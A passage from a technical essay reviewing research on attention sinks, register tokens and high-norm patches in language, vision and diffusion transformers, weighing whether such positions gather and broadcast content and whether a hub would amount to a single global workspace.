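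But the evidence that sink heads provide most of this positional information is weak. In Llama-3.2-1B, Ruscio and colleagues zeroed the 52 heads that attended most to the sink, which reduced the dependence of attention scores on absolute position by 8%. Zeroing 52 random heads reduced it by 17%.

### Moving the BOS token

Ruscio and colleagues tested whether a sink belongs to a token or to a position by moving the BOS token so that eight tokens preceded it. It became a strong sink there, receiving 92% of the attention in its strongest head in Llama-3.2-1B and 94% in Mistral. When they replaced BOS with a random uncommon token, the first position in the Llama model received less than 5% of the attention in every head. They conclude that the sink belongs to the token.

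Despite an apparent conflict, this may be compatible with the finding that almost any token acquires massive activations at the first position. The two results partly measure different things, since that finding concerns the activations that the first position produces and this one concerns where attention goes when BOS is elsewhere. They can both hold if almost any token can become a sink by standing first and BOS can also become one elsewhere because of its own learned vector. The Llama model appears to have used both mechanisms at once. After the move, the ordinary token now in first place still received 59% of the attention in its strongest head. This and the 92% at position 8 add up to more than 100%, so the two sinks must have served different heads or layers.

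The random-token result is harder to explain. Kiya and colleagues found that most heads in Llama-3.2-3B still had a first-position sink without any BOS token. They measured attention as well as massive activations, so the fact that sinks and massive activations can occur separately doesn't explain the difference. The smaller model or the choice of replacement tokens may explain it. In Mistral, the experiment doesn't show suppression, because the reported upper limit after the replacement, 40%, is higher than the 27% that BOS received in its usual place.

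The moved BOS token also bears on the hub question because it could attend to eight tokens and pass on information from them. Topic accuracy at the BOS token rose from 0.31 to 0.37 in Llama, which is within the noise, and stayed at 0.34 in Mistral. So there is no sign that the sink began to gather content once it could attend to other tokens. The test is weak, though, because eight tokens may not reveal much about a topic and neither model had learned to use a BOS token in that position.

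### Tags from separators and punctuation

Separators, full stops and other later tokens can also become sinks. The argument from the mask doesn't apply to them, because they can attend to earlier tokens. In *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) propose that such sinks "catch, tag, and release" other tokens. A sink draws attention from a group of tokens (catch), adds the same vector to each of them (tag), and leaves them in the residual stream, where later layers can use the tag to identify the group (release).

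They illustrate this with a task in which a model must average the numbers after a separator. Each token is a pair whose second entry is the tag. A number $x$ becomes $(x, -1)$, and the separator becomes $(0, -s)$, where $s$ is large. Suppose $s$ is 20 and the input is 3, 1, separator, 0, 2.

| | 3 | 1 | Separator | 0 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag at the start | −1 | −1 | −20 | −1 | −1 |
| Tag after the first layer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
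| Attention from the last token in the second layer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first layer, the last token's score for the separator is 20 and its next highest score is 7, so nearly all of its attention goes to the separator. The token 0 also attends almost entirely to the separator, which adds 20 to the tags of both tokens. The tokens before the separator can't attend to it, so their tags don't get this increase. In the second layer, the last token attends equally to everything with a large tag and computes the correct average, 1.

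The separator in this example attends only to itself and sends the same vector whatever the numbers are. The input affects only which tokens receive the tag, and the causal mask determines which ones do. So a constant update can give later layers useful information about the structure of a text, such as where a section begins, even though the sink has gathered no information.

Zhang and colleagues write that tasks like this one require the mechanism, but their theorem proves only that particular weights solve the task. Other weights might solve it in another way.

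The head with two sinks that tag different groups of tokens is in layer 3 of Microsoft's language model Phi-3 Medium. Similar groups were visible in layer 17. To test whether the mechanism matters, Zhang and colleagues compressed the model by half with three methods, only one of which deliberately preserves the low-rank parts of the weight matrices. That method kept a sink that the other two lost. The three compressed models performed similarly on MMLU without worked examples in the prompt, but the gap between them widened as they were given up to five examples. One of the models that had lost the sink gained nothing from the examples.

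This fits the idea that tags help a model keep examples apart. However, the compression methods differ in much more than their effect on sinks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the tags. Removing only the tag vector would be a better test.

The final version of the work, *Attention Sinks*, reports that tags carry meaningful information, such as whether a statement is true. This result is more favourable to hubs. If a full stop's value vector differs between true and false statements, the full stop must have gathered something from the sentence. But the tag in a head's output could also vary while the sink's value vector stays fixed, because a statement's truth might change how strongly recipients attend to the sink. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to probe the sink's value vector by itself, then swap it between a true and a false statement to see whether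 later layers use it.

The same ambiguity affects *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, which describes a classifier that uses attention to sinks to predict whether a model's answer is false. The classifier relies most on sinks with long value vectors, which suggests that sinks that add something are more informative than those that add nothing. But its input is the amount of attention, which depends partly on the queries of the tokens attending to the sinks, so the result doesn't show that the sinks themselves hold information about the answer.

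### Secondary sinks

Sinks that form late are the most promising candidates for gathering information, because they spend many layers as ordinary tokens first. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, call them secondary sinks, as opposed to primary sinks such as BOS, which form in the first few layers. They used a reasoning model derived from Qwen2.5-14B to write solutions to 30 competition math problems, then fed the solutions to models from 11 families. They counted a token after BOS as a sink if its vector had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the BOS vector.

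| Model | Main layers where secondary sinks form | Number in 30 texts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 22 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11 and 12 | 32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16 | 134 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8 and 9 | 7,662 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7 to 9 | 33,727 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 11 and 12 | 95,854 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 0 |

Nearly all the models with secondary sinks are Qwen models or derived from them, so the phenomenon isn't general. Training on mathematics strengthens it. Qwen2-7B had 7 secondary sinks in these texts, while Qwen2-Math-7B had 68,709.

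In the DeepSeek model, the secondary sinks in one text were at positions 1120, 2768 and 9530. Up to layer 22, they looked like any other token. The feed-forward network in that layer then gave them a long vector pointing in the same direction as the BOS token's, after which their keys and values became shorter than usual. Secondary sinks receive less attention than BOS and last for 2 to 22 layers. They tend to appear where attention to BOS is weakest, so Wong and colleagues suggest that they compensate for this weakness.

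Many secondary sinks are line breaks or spaces, but some are digits. In the DeepSeek model, 18% were the token "1". Most digits in a mathematical solution don't become sinks, so the context must somehow determine which ones do. Wong and colleagues found that future sinks already formed a separate cluster by layer 19. When they replaced a future sink's vector in an earlier layer with the average vector of ordinary tokens, the sink often failed to appear. This happened more often when the replacement was closer to layer 22.

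These positions may therefore have gathered information about their context before they become sinks. But the network uses that information to determine whether to write a nearly fixed vector there. Later tokens can detect from this vector that the position is a sink. Whether they can also read the information it gathered depends on how much of that information survives normalisation.

### What a later sink has left to pass on

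Suppose a position has collected content of length 1, and a feed-forward network then adds a sink vector of length $n$ at right angles to it. The next normalisation shrinks the content to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+n^2}}$$

of its usual scale. This is 32% for $n = 3$, 10% for $n = 10$ and 1% for $n = 100$. If a head gives the sink 80% of its attention, it receives as much of this content as it would from an ordinary token with 26%, 8% or 0.8% of its attention.

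A weak sink could therefore still deliver a useful amount of content, while a strong one could deliver hardly any. The cosine threshold of 0.95 allows both, since it corresponds to an $n$ of about 3. Wong and colleagues found that sinks with longer vectors tend to receive more attention and last longer, so the sinks that look most like hubs on an attention map should have the least readable content.

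The calculation assumes that a head's value matrix treats all directions alike. A head could learn to ignore the sink direction and amplify the rest. The short value vectors that Wong and colleagues measured limit how much information the head could get this way, but the measurements don't show whether the small remainder is constant. The content may also become readable again when the sink fades. Wong and colleagues did not test what secondary sinks transmit, and they leave open how these sinks affect the generated text.

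Sinks that form early face another obstacle besides massive activations. A full stop can acquire these activations because, in the first few layers, it attends mostly to itself, whatever came before. This makes it a sink, but also prevents it from gathering much information in those layers about the sentence it would summarise. BERT's separators also attended almost only to themselves and each other. Secondary sinks don't have this problem, because they form later and may have attended widely before then.

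A sink and a summary position are different concepts. A summary position collects content from the preceding text so that later tokens can read it there. A full stop is a plausible place for a summary because it comes after the whole sentence and has little meaning of its own. A summary has to vary with the text, but it doesn't have to attract a large share of attention, since later tokens might read it only when its content is relevant.

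One model could use some punctuation marks as sinks and others to store context. In LLaMA2-7B, only the first full stop or line break has massive activations, and the template test by Chen, Lee and colleagues suggests that it provides no important summary in the middle layers. However, the test didn't alter later full stops, which could store context as ordinary positions. The truth probes in *Attention Sinks* are the most direct evidence that punctuation conveys context, but they don't establish where that information is stored.

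### Opening the mask for the first token

*BOS Summary* changes the causal mask so that, while the model processes a prompt, the first token can attend to the entire prompt in one chosen layer. Every other token keeps its ordinary mask, and the weights don't change. In graph terms, the first position gets incoming links from the whole prompt in that layer.

A model couldn't use this mask in ordinary training, where it has to predict every next token. The first position would attend to the tokens to be predicted and could pass information about them to all the other positions. This isn't a problem for a complete prompt, because the model doesn't have to predict any of it.

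With the change, the first position does gather and carry some information about the input. The researchers took 500 questions about images and tried to match each first-position vector to its input, using the average of the other tokens' vectors as a signature for each input. They correctly matched up to 68% of inputs in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.2% by chance. Without the change, the vector was almost the same for every input. However, identifying one input out of 500 takes only about nine bits of information.

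Yoo and colleagues saw almost no effect when they relaxed the causal mask for sinks in omnimodal models, but they relaxed it only after the sinks had formed. *BOS Summary* can relax the mask earlier. In Qwen2.5-VL, the first position's vector then varied between inputs about as much as an ordinary token's, relative to the vector's length. That much variation would be hard to get if a massive constant still dominated the vector, so the change probably also disrupted the massive activations.

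The position also became less of a sink, with its share of attention falling by 52 percentage points in Qwen3-VL-8B but by only 2 in Llama-3.1-8B. In at least some models, then, when the first position carries content, it loses some of the attention that made it look like a hub.

The modified models also answered more questions correctly. The table gives each model's average accuracy over four benchmarks, always with a step-by-step reasoning prompt. ZeroTuning changes only how much attention the first token receives, while SinkTrack writes information about the input into the first position.

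| Model and type of task | Unmodified | ZeroTuning | SinkTrack | BOS Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, images | 72.6% | 74.0% | 73.9% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, images | 77.3% | 74.8% | 74.6% | 78.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B, images | 67.0% | 65.6% | 65.8% | 68.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B, images | 72.7% | 71.5% | 71.2% | 73.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, text | 56.2% | 56.8% | 57.3% | 60.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B, text | 68.0% | 69.3% | 69.2% | 70.8% |

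The gains are consistent, but it is unclear whether they come from the content SinkTrack adds. ZeroTuning adds no content, yet the two methods' averages never differ by more than half a point. Llama-3.1-8B improved most, but the step-by-step prompt had lowered its accuracy on three of the four benchmarks, so part of its gain makes up for that loss.

Over much of the network's depth, accuracy also hardly depended on the layer at which the mask opened. If later tokens had to read the summary for the method to work, opening the mask late should help less, because fewer layers remain in which to read it. The researchers acknowledge that their measurements don't separate the effect of the summary from that of the attention it frees for other tokens.

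Fine-tuning could teach a model to use the new content. The researchers fine-tuned three models on two tasks, with and without the open mask, and the open mask improved accuracy by 0.7 to 3.1 points in all six comparisons. They ran each comparison only once, and these results don't isolate the effect of the content either.

If the content does help, it may mostly help tokens in the prompt, because tokens in the answer could already attend to every prompt token directly. A token near the start of the prompt normally can't receive information from a question at the end, but now it can, by attending to the first position in a later layer. Lee warns that squeezing many messages into one vector of fixed size can distort or lose them, which limits how much detail the first position could pass on.

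To test whether the relay matters, researchers could open the mask as before but replace the first position's vector with the one from a different prompt. If accuracy stayed the same, the benefit would have to come from the change in attention. If the model's answers shifted towards the other prompt, later positions would be using information the first position had gathered.

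## Register tokens and high-norm patches in models without a causal mask

In a vision transformer, any position can collect content from the whole image in one layer and send it to every other position in the next. In a model with 101 positions, each position can relay information between 9,900 ordered pairs of other positions, compared with at most 2,500 under a causal mask. So if training turns sinks into hubs in any transformer, it should do so in these models.

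### High-norm patches

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) reported bright spots on the attention maps of most vision transformers they examined, often over empty background. In the giant version of DINOv2, the spots fell on high-norm patches, whose final vectors were about ten times longer than usual. Most patches had a norm below 100, while 2.37% had a norm above 150. The long vectors emerged around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training. Of the six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest had them.

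High-norm patches tend to look like their neighbours. A patch of plain sky surrounded by more sky is redundant, so the network can overwrite it and lose little information. Darcet and colleagues trained linear models to predict facts about a patch or its image from a single token, to find out what the overwritten vectors contained.

| What the model predicts | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
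|---|---|---|---|
| The patch's position, accuracy | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| The patch's pixels, error | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| ImageNet class, accuracy | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Aircraft type, accuracy | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Car model, accuracy | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
| Bird species, accuracy | 18.6% | 84.9% | 91.3% |

High-norm patches hold less information than other patches about their own position and pixel values, and more about the image as a whole. The second difference is small on ImageNet but very large when the task is to tell apart types of aircraft, cars or birds. Darcet and colleagues hypothesise that large models recognise redundant patches and use them to "store, process and retrieve" global information.

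The probes are evidence that a high-norm patch stores global information, but they can't show whether other positions retrieve it, because the classifier isn't part of the model. Ordinary patches also hold some global information, since a classifier can correctly predict the ImageNet class from one of them about two times in three.

### Adding registers

If the network repurposes background patches because it lacks spare positions, adding positions should stop it from doing so. Darcet and colleagues therefore added register tokens to the input. Each register starts as a learned vector, the same for every image. It passes through all the layers alongside the patches, and the model discards it at the end. *Memory Transformer* (Burtsev and colleagues, 2020) had already introduced the mechanism for text, where extra memory tokens improved machine translation.

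Darcet and colleagues trained DINOv2, OpenCLIP and the supervised model DeiT-III with and without registers. With registers, the high-norm patches disappeared from all three. A single register was enough to clean up DINOv2's attention maps, but the researchers used four, which add less than 2% to the computation. DINOv2's segmentation score on ADE20K rose from 46.6 to 47.9 and its ImageNet accuracy from 84.3% to 84.8%. The gain was much larger when DINOv2 was used with LOST, a method that locates objects without labels by comparing patches. LOST's success rate on one dataset rose from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2 but fell from 38.8% to 37.1% with OpenCLIP.

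The registers took over the content of the high-norm patches as well as their norms. In a DINOv2 model with one register, a classifier recognised the aircraft type from the register 71.1% of the time, compared with 73.3% from high-norm patches in the same model without a register. Accuracy from ordinary patches was around 15% in both models.

The register results are better evidence of gathering than the patch results because a register's starting vector is the same for every image. Any information about the image in its later vector must have come from other positions through attention. Registers in this model therefore pass the first two tests for a hub position, which are gathering content and carrying it.

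While examining OpenCLIP's different response to LOST, Darcet and colleagues found that high-norm patches stood out clearly in maps made from the keys and queries of the attention block that LOST used, but not in the map made from the values. They suggest that the value matrix maps the outlying part of these vectors to nearly zero. Other positions could then attend to a patch because of its key without receiving the outlying part. Darcet and colleagues judged the maps by eye, and the values might still transmit other content.

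### Moving the high norms to an untrained token

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the high-norm patch vectors to a few neurons, the individual units inside feed-forward blocks. In a base-sized OpenCLIP model, these vectors appear after the feed-forward block of layer 6. Fewer than ten neurons in that block are consistently very active at high-norm patches, and the class token's attention concentrates on those patches immediately afterwards. Massive activations in language models similarly originate in one early block.

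These "register neurons" control where high-norm vectors appear. Jiang and colleagues copied each neuron's highest activation in the image to a patch of their choice and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The high norm and the attention moved to that patch. By choosing several patches, they could arrange the high norms in the shape of a heart. Changing random neurons had little effect.

They then moved the activations off the image to an extra token, which started as a vector of zeros and had not been used in training. The table shows how well a linear classifier predicted the ImageNet class from different tokens in the large version of DINOv2.

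| Token | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Class token | 85.6% |
| Patch at the centre of the image | 73.3% |
| High-norm patch | 84.5% |
| Trained register | 83.1% |
| Untrained extra token | 84.5% |

An extra token that starts with no content, and was never trained to gather global content, ends up as informative as a high-norm patch. Gathering this content therefore doesn't require a particular patch or a learned register. It may not require the register neurons either, because an extra token might gather global content without them.

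Setting the register neurons to zero without moving their activations lowered OpenCLIP's classification accuracy by about 20%. Moving the activations to the extra token instead kept accuracy at 71.3%. The model evidently needs the high-norm vector somewhere, but Jiang and colleagues report that a bias in the attention calculation can take its place. If the bias is the same for every image, it can't give other positions any information about the image, so the model may depend on the sink mainly for a constant.

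### Which claims hold in other architectures

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues tested five claims from the original study on a wider range of models, including Swin, which restricts attention to windows of the image, and PVT, which shrinks the grid of patches in stages.

| Claim | Standard vision transformers | Swin and PVT |
|---|---|---|
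| Bright spots on attention maps are high-norm tokens | True of the giant DINOv2, but in the large one a patch can draw heavy attention without a high norm | – |
| High norms arise in models with over 300 million parameters | True, but they also arise in smaller OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models | They arise in models below 90 million parameters |
| They appear in redundant regions | True of the giant DINOv2, OpenCLIP-B and DeiT-III-M | Barely true of Swin, not true of PVT |
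| They hold global rather than local information | Mostly true | Mixed |
| Registers remove the spots without loss of accuracy | True of DINOv2 | – |

The first row shows that high attention and a high norm can occur separately in vision models too. To test the fourth claim, Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the ImageNet probe. They defined high-norm tokens as the 2% with the largest norms in each model, even in models where no token's norm stood out.

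| Model | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | Class token or average of all patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, giant | 50.0% | 68.3% | 81.6% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 59.2% | 69.5% | 75.8% |
| DeiT-III-M | 69.2% | 79.0% | 81.1% |
| DINOv2, small | 55.6% | 57.0% | 74.8% |
| Swin-S | 74.1% | 76.2% | 82.0% |
| PVT-b2 | 69.3% | 63.5% | 80.9% |

The small DINOv2, which serves as a control, has no real outliers, and its longest vectors are hardly more informative than the rest. In PVT, the high-norm patches are less informative about the image than ordinary ones, but their position can be decoded from them with 100% accuracy. A high norm therefore doesn't indicate global content in every architecture.

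Baxevanakis and colleagues also gave DINOv2's classifier the registers along with the class token and the average patch. Accuracy rose from 86.62% to 86.74% in the large model and fell slightly in the two smaller ones. The registers contained little information about the image's class that wasn't also in the other two inputs. The class token and patches may have got their class information from the registers, or they may have got it without them.

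### Whether a register's content depends on the image

Haoqi Wang and colleagues argued in *SINDER* (2024) that high-norm tokens do not depend on the image. They found that these tokens' vectors were almost identical across images, and they could predict the vectors' direction from the model's weights. Their claim seems incompatible with probes that recognise aircraft from a single high-norm patch.

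*Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (Lappe and Giese, 2025) explains how both findings can be right. In the giant DINOv2 with registers, the register with the highest norm had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images. A few channels with extreme values dominate that figure. Two vectors of equal length with this cosine still differ by about 5% of their length, and this register's vector is about ten times as long as those of other tokens. The difference between images is therefore about half the length of an ordinary token's vector.

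Attention can read a small difference between two register vectors if the model first shrinks their extreme channels. The layer normalisation in these models can do this because it multiplies each channel by a learned scale. It also divides the whole vector by its size, but that shrinks all channels equally. Suppose a register holds (100, 3) for one image and (100, −3) for another. Ignoring the division, learned scales of 0.01 and 1 turn these into (1, 3) and (1, −3), so the channel that differs is now the larger one.

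| | First image | Second image | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before scaling | (100, 3) | (100, −3) | 0.998 |
| After scaling | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | −0.8 |

The two vectors look the same before the scaling and nearly opposite after it. Lappe and Giese found that the giant model's normalisation does scale down the extreme channels before attention. A high cosine similarity between sinks, including the CLIP sinks that Fan and colleagues measured, is therefore weak evidence that they send a constant.

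They also tested whether the class token takes information from the registers, by letting it attend in the last layer either only to registers or only to patches. They compared each result with the normal output using centred kernel alignment, which measures whether the same images are similar to each other in two sets of vectors. Patches alone reproduced the normal output almost perfectly in the small and base models, but not in the giant model, where registers alone came closer. For one image, the contribution of the patches was at right angles to the full output.

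This is evidence that a recipient uses content from registers. Centred kernel alignment subtracts the average vector first, so a contribution that is the same for every image does not affect the score. The registers' contribution must therefore vary with the image. However, some of that variation could come from the class token's own query, which may divide attention among the registers differently for each image.

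The test covers only one recipient, however, whereas a hub has to deliver content to many positions.

### Swapping registers between images

Even if a classifier can decode global information at a position, a swap test is needed to show that other positions receive and use it. Every position uses the same query, key and value matrices, so a register whose vector resembles the class token's would collect much the same content, even if no later layer reads it.

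In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) ran the experiment on DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, both with four registers. After every layer, they replaced the registers with zeros, with their averages over 5,000 images, with random noise of the same mean and variance, or with registers from other images. The table gives the results for the small models. Patch similarity is the cosine similarity between patch vectors with and without the replacement.

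| Model and registers | Classification | Segmentation | Patch similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, unchanged | 67.3% | 71.3% | 1.000 |
| DINOv2, zeros | 48.4% | 61.7% | 0.605 |
| DINOv2, averages | 67.0% | 71.6% | 0.959 |
| DINOv2, noise | 67.0% | 71.5% | 0.955 |
| DINOv2, other images | 67.8% | 71.2% | 0.952 |
| DINOv3, unchanged | 62.0% | 78.5% | 1.000 |
| DINOv3, zeros | 25.4% | 47.6% | 0.584 |
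| DINOv3, averages | 62.1% | 78.6% | 0.999 |
| DINOv3, noise | 62.0% | 78.6% | 0.998 |
| DINOv3, other images | 62.0% | 78.6% | 0.998 |

Registers from another image work as well as the image's own, even though replacing the registers with zeros makes them look indispensable. If the class token had relied on the registers to identify the object, another image's registers should have misled it. Replacing the class token with its average reduced classification accuracy to 0.1%, which is chance level, so the method can detect when a model depends on a token's content. The base-sized models showed the same pattern.

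Parodi and colleagues could also decode the image's class from individual registers, so the registers held information about the image that the tasks did not need from them. Swapping registers did affect the patches. In DINOv2, it changed the patch vectors by roughly 30% of their length, yet segmentation, which uses those vectors directly, was as accurate as before. In DINOv3, the change was only about 6%.

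The main weakness of Parodi and colleagues' study is that it tested small and base models, where hubs are least likely. Lappe and Giese found that the class token attends mainly to registers only in the large and giant versions of DINOv2, the same sizes in which Darcet and colleagues saw high-norm patches. Swapping registers in the giant model would be a much harder test of the no-hub view. The study also covered only classification and segmentation, and the researchers note that generating images or adapting to new tasks might need more of what registers contain.

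Value-swapping experiments by Fesser and colleagues in pretrained vision transformers agree with this. Most register sinks in the giant DINOv2 behave like no-ops, but some have longer value vectors. Replacing one of those vectors with the value from another image's sink changed the patches much less than replacing it with an ordinary token's value. The researchers conclude that the shared update from these sinks is "largely image-invariant" in the heads they tested.

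One recent result appears to suggest the opposite. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a combination of a few features, to layer 8 of the small DINOv2. Removing the five most active features from the registers lowered the similarity between the model's representation and the original by 48%, compared with 0.3% for high-norm patches. They describe the register features as semantic and far more important than the patch features.

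But removing the five least active register features lowered the similarity by 47%, so the damage hardly depended on which features were removed. The autoencoder may have caused much of the damage, because its reconstructions of registers had a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 with the originals. The comparison with patches is also doubtful, since the small DINOv2 has no real high-norm patches. Varma and colleagues suggest that the registers serve a general stabilising function rather than one specific to the image.

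Studies also disagree about the effect of replacing registers with averages, and this discrepancy is harder to explain. Varma and colleagues report that replacing two registers reduced similarity by about half, but Parodi and colleagues replaced all four in the same model and still measured a patch similarity of 0.959. The two studies may have computed or inserted the averages differently. I give more weight to Parodi and colleagues because they got the same result with three kinds of replacement and two model sizes.

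Registers can serve as a channel for information when a model is designed to use them that way. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) describes a model that processes several images together and gives each image its own registers, which are designed as hubs that collect information and exchange it across images. DINOv2's registers were not designed for this role, and its patches can attend to each other directly.

### Vision-encoder sinks in language models

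In models that answer questions about images, a language model also receives the encoder's patches, including the sinks. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) studied this in LLaVA-7B in *To Sink or Not to Sink*. Typically, three to five tokens per image have a norm above 100 in the encoder. Each of these received 1.13% of the language model's attention on average, compared with 0.15% for other image tokens and 1.27% for sinks that formed inside the language model.

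Sinks from the encoder have extreme values in channels 982, 2494 and 3263, while the language model's own sinks have them in channels 1415 and 2533. Luo and colleagues point out that earlier work identified visual sinks by the language model's sink channels, so its finding that visual sinks are dispensable may not apply to sinks from the encoder.

To see what the encoder's sinks contain, they blocked attention to the image tokens inside the language model, so that each token passed through it without exchanging information with the others. They then read off the words the model predicted from each token. Across 300 pictures of cats, the sinks were strongly associated with the word "cat", while other tokens gave far fewer related words. The same held for 300 pictures of people. This is good evidence that the sinks represent the picture's main subject in a form the language model can interpret.

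Their attention maps are weaker evidence. Luo and colleagues infer that a sink captures high-level context because patches across the whole foreground or background attend to it. But attention towards a sink shows which patches could receive information from it, not what it has collected from them.

Luo and colleagues tested how the language model uses the sinks by giving it either the sinks alone or only the other image tokens. They took 600 questions from five benchmarks and had GPT-4o rate how complex each image was and how much each question concerned the whole scene. With the sinks alone, the model did well on questions about the whole scene in simple images. On questions about local detail in complex images, it did better without the sinks.

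The language model can therefore use scene-level information in the sinks, and this can be enough to answer some questions. But the model may not rely on that information when it also has the other patches. Fan and colleagues found that removing the sinks from LLaVA's input hardly changed its scores. The two results are consistent if the sinks hold a coarse summary that the other tokens also provide.

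Another experiment by Luo and colleagues is closer to a test of broadcasting. They moved the sinks to the front of the image so that every other image token could attend to them despite the language model's causal mask. The table shows accuracy on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about images.

| Model | Original order | Sinks first |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-4B | 62.9% | 63.3% |
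| Phi-3.5 Vision | 43.1% | 43.5% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 37.2% | 37.7% |
| Molmo-7B | 49.4% | 51.2% |

All four models improved, but three of them by half a point or less. Luo and colleagues obtained larger gains by training separate connections for sinks and other tokens and adjusting how much the language model used each. The average over four general benchmarks rose by 0.04 to 5.79 points, depending on the model. The method changes how the language model receives all image tokens, so the gains don't isolate what the sinks contribute. Replacing only the sinks with those from a different picture would show whether the answers change to match that picture.

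### Sinks in diffusion models

Diffusion language models start from text in which some or all tokens are masked and fill in the gaps over many steps. Attention runs in both directions, so their sinks could gather content much as a register can. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that these sinks often shift from one step to the next, and that the models remain robust when the sinks are masked out. This robustness is evidence against many positions depending on the sinks for information, but the study does not establish what the sinks store.

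*One Token Is Enough* measured the value vectors of these moving sinks in two such models, LLaDA and Dream. In LLaDA, their average length was 2.36, compared with 7.60 for other tokens. In Dream, the lengths were 3.15 and 7.79. The sinks' values stayed short, as a no-op requires, even though these positions could attend to the whole text. But at 31% and 40% of the usual length, they exceed the 20% limit that Fesser and colleagues used for no-op-like sinks, so they could still send a weak constant or a little content.

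The researchers then gave a model a fixed sink, an extra token that every position could attend to but that could attend only to itself. This token can't gather information from other tokens, so it is more like the first token of a causal model than a register. They trained 500-million-parameter models with and without the sink, as well as a version with the sink's value vector set to zero in every layer.

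| Benchmark | No extra token | Extra token | Extra token with zero value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 44.7% | 55.5% | 55.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 27.1% | 32.2% | 32.9% |
| RACE | 31.3% | 33.8% | 32.9% |
| HellaSwag | 35.2% | 48.9% | 48.8% |
| PIQA | 55.3% | 63.4% | 64.1% |

With a value of zero, the token can't transmit content or even a constant, but nearly all of the benefit remains. Placing the token at the end of the text worked about as well as placing it at the start, and adding two or four tokens helped little more than adding one. The models evidently lacked a stable place for unneeded attention. This result concerns only the added token, so the ordinary sinks' short value vectors are still the evidence that a position able to gather information from other tokens can serve mainly as a no-op. Still, an empty alternative should not have helped so much if those sinks had supplied content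 that other positions needed.

In diffusion models for images, different registers seem to take on different roles. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) probed the registers of such a model in the fifth of its 12 blocks. The registers with the highest norms gave the lowest accuracy, while those with moderate norms encoded varied information about the image. In one picture, some moderate-norm registers attended to the jungle in the background and others to the bird, its beak or the branch. In that model, the positions that look most like hubs are the least informative, so the registers with moderate norms are a better place to look for one.

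## Whether a hub position would unify a workspace

Even a position that passed all four tests for a hub would not by itself show that a transformer has one workspace. An argument from hubs to unity needs three premises:

1. Many positions read from one position.
2. If many positions read from one source, its contents are globally available.
3. If contents are globally available through one source, the system has one workspace.

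An attention map seems to establish the first premise for any strong sink, and the other two premises sound almost like definitions. How much the argument shows depends on what the sink contributes.

| | No-op | Constant update | Content broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do many positions attend to the source? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What do they receive? | Almost nothing | The same vector for every input | Information about the input |
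| Is content about the input globally available? | No | No | Yes, if the recipients use it |
| Must there be only one workspace? | No | No | No |

The argument's first premise fails if attention to the sink is a no-op, because the attending positions read almost nothing from it. If the attention instead adds a constant update, the second premise fails, because no selected content has become available. The compressed middle layers of language models don't support the argument either, because the direction that dominates them is also nearly constant.

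A content broadcast satisfies the first two premises but not the third, because a network could have two hubs. Suppose one register in a vision transformer collects information about the animal in a picture, and another collects information about the background. Each sends its content to every patch through its own heads, and neither reads the other. Both would be hub positions, but their contents would never compete for room, and nothing would settle a conflict if one held "polar bear" and the other "desert". The conclusion requires a single store for which contents compete, and the number of positions that read from a hub doesn't establish that there is one.

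### Conversations that share a first position

A counterexample from outside the literature on sinks shows more directly why a common source is not enough. Suppose a language model handles two conversations at once, one about taxes and one about roses. Both start with the same BOS token, whose vector under a causal mask is the same in both at every layer. Every later position in either conversation can attend to it.

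If reading from a common sink made positions part of one workspace, the two conversations would share a workspace. So would every other conversation with that model. But nothing a user types about taxes can affect what the model computes about roses. If $x_i$ is the input vector at any position after the first in one conversation, and $y_j^{(\ell)}$ is the vector at position $j$ of the other after $\ell$ layers, then

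$$\frac{\partial y_j^{(\ell)}}{\partial x_i} = 0$$

for every $i$, $j$ and $\ell$.

Separate conversations can share real content, not only a constant. A shop might place the same instructions, including its refund policy, before every conversation with its chatbot. The vectors at those positions are again identical across conversations, and later positions use them to answer questions about refunds. If the shop changes the policy, the answers change in every conversation. The conversations nevertheless remain as separate as before, which counts against the reply that a constant fails to unify its readers only because it lacks real content.

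Another reply is that unity requires the same physical state, whereas two conversations normally have separate copies of identical vectors. But to save memory, some serving software, such as vLLM, can store the keys and values of a shared opening once and let many conversations read them. The conversations still can't affect each other, because later tokens never change the stored keys and values. Apart from rounding, the model writes the same text whether or not this option is on. If physical sharing created unity, an operator could merge thousands of workspaces by changing a memory setting, without changing anything the model computes. That conflicts with a functional theory such as global workspace theory, which identifies a workspace by what it does and not by how it is stored.

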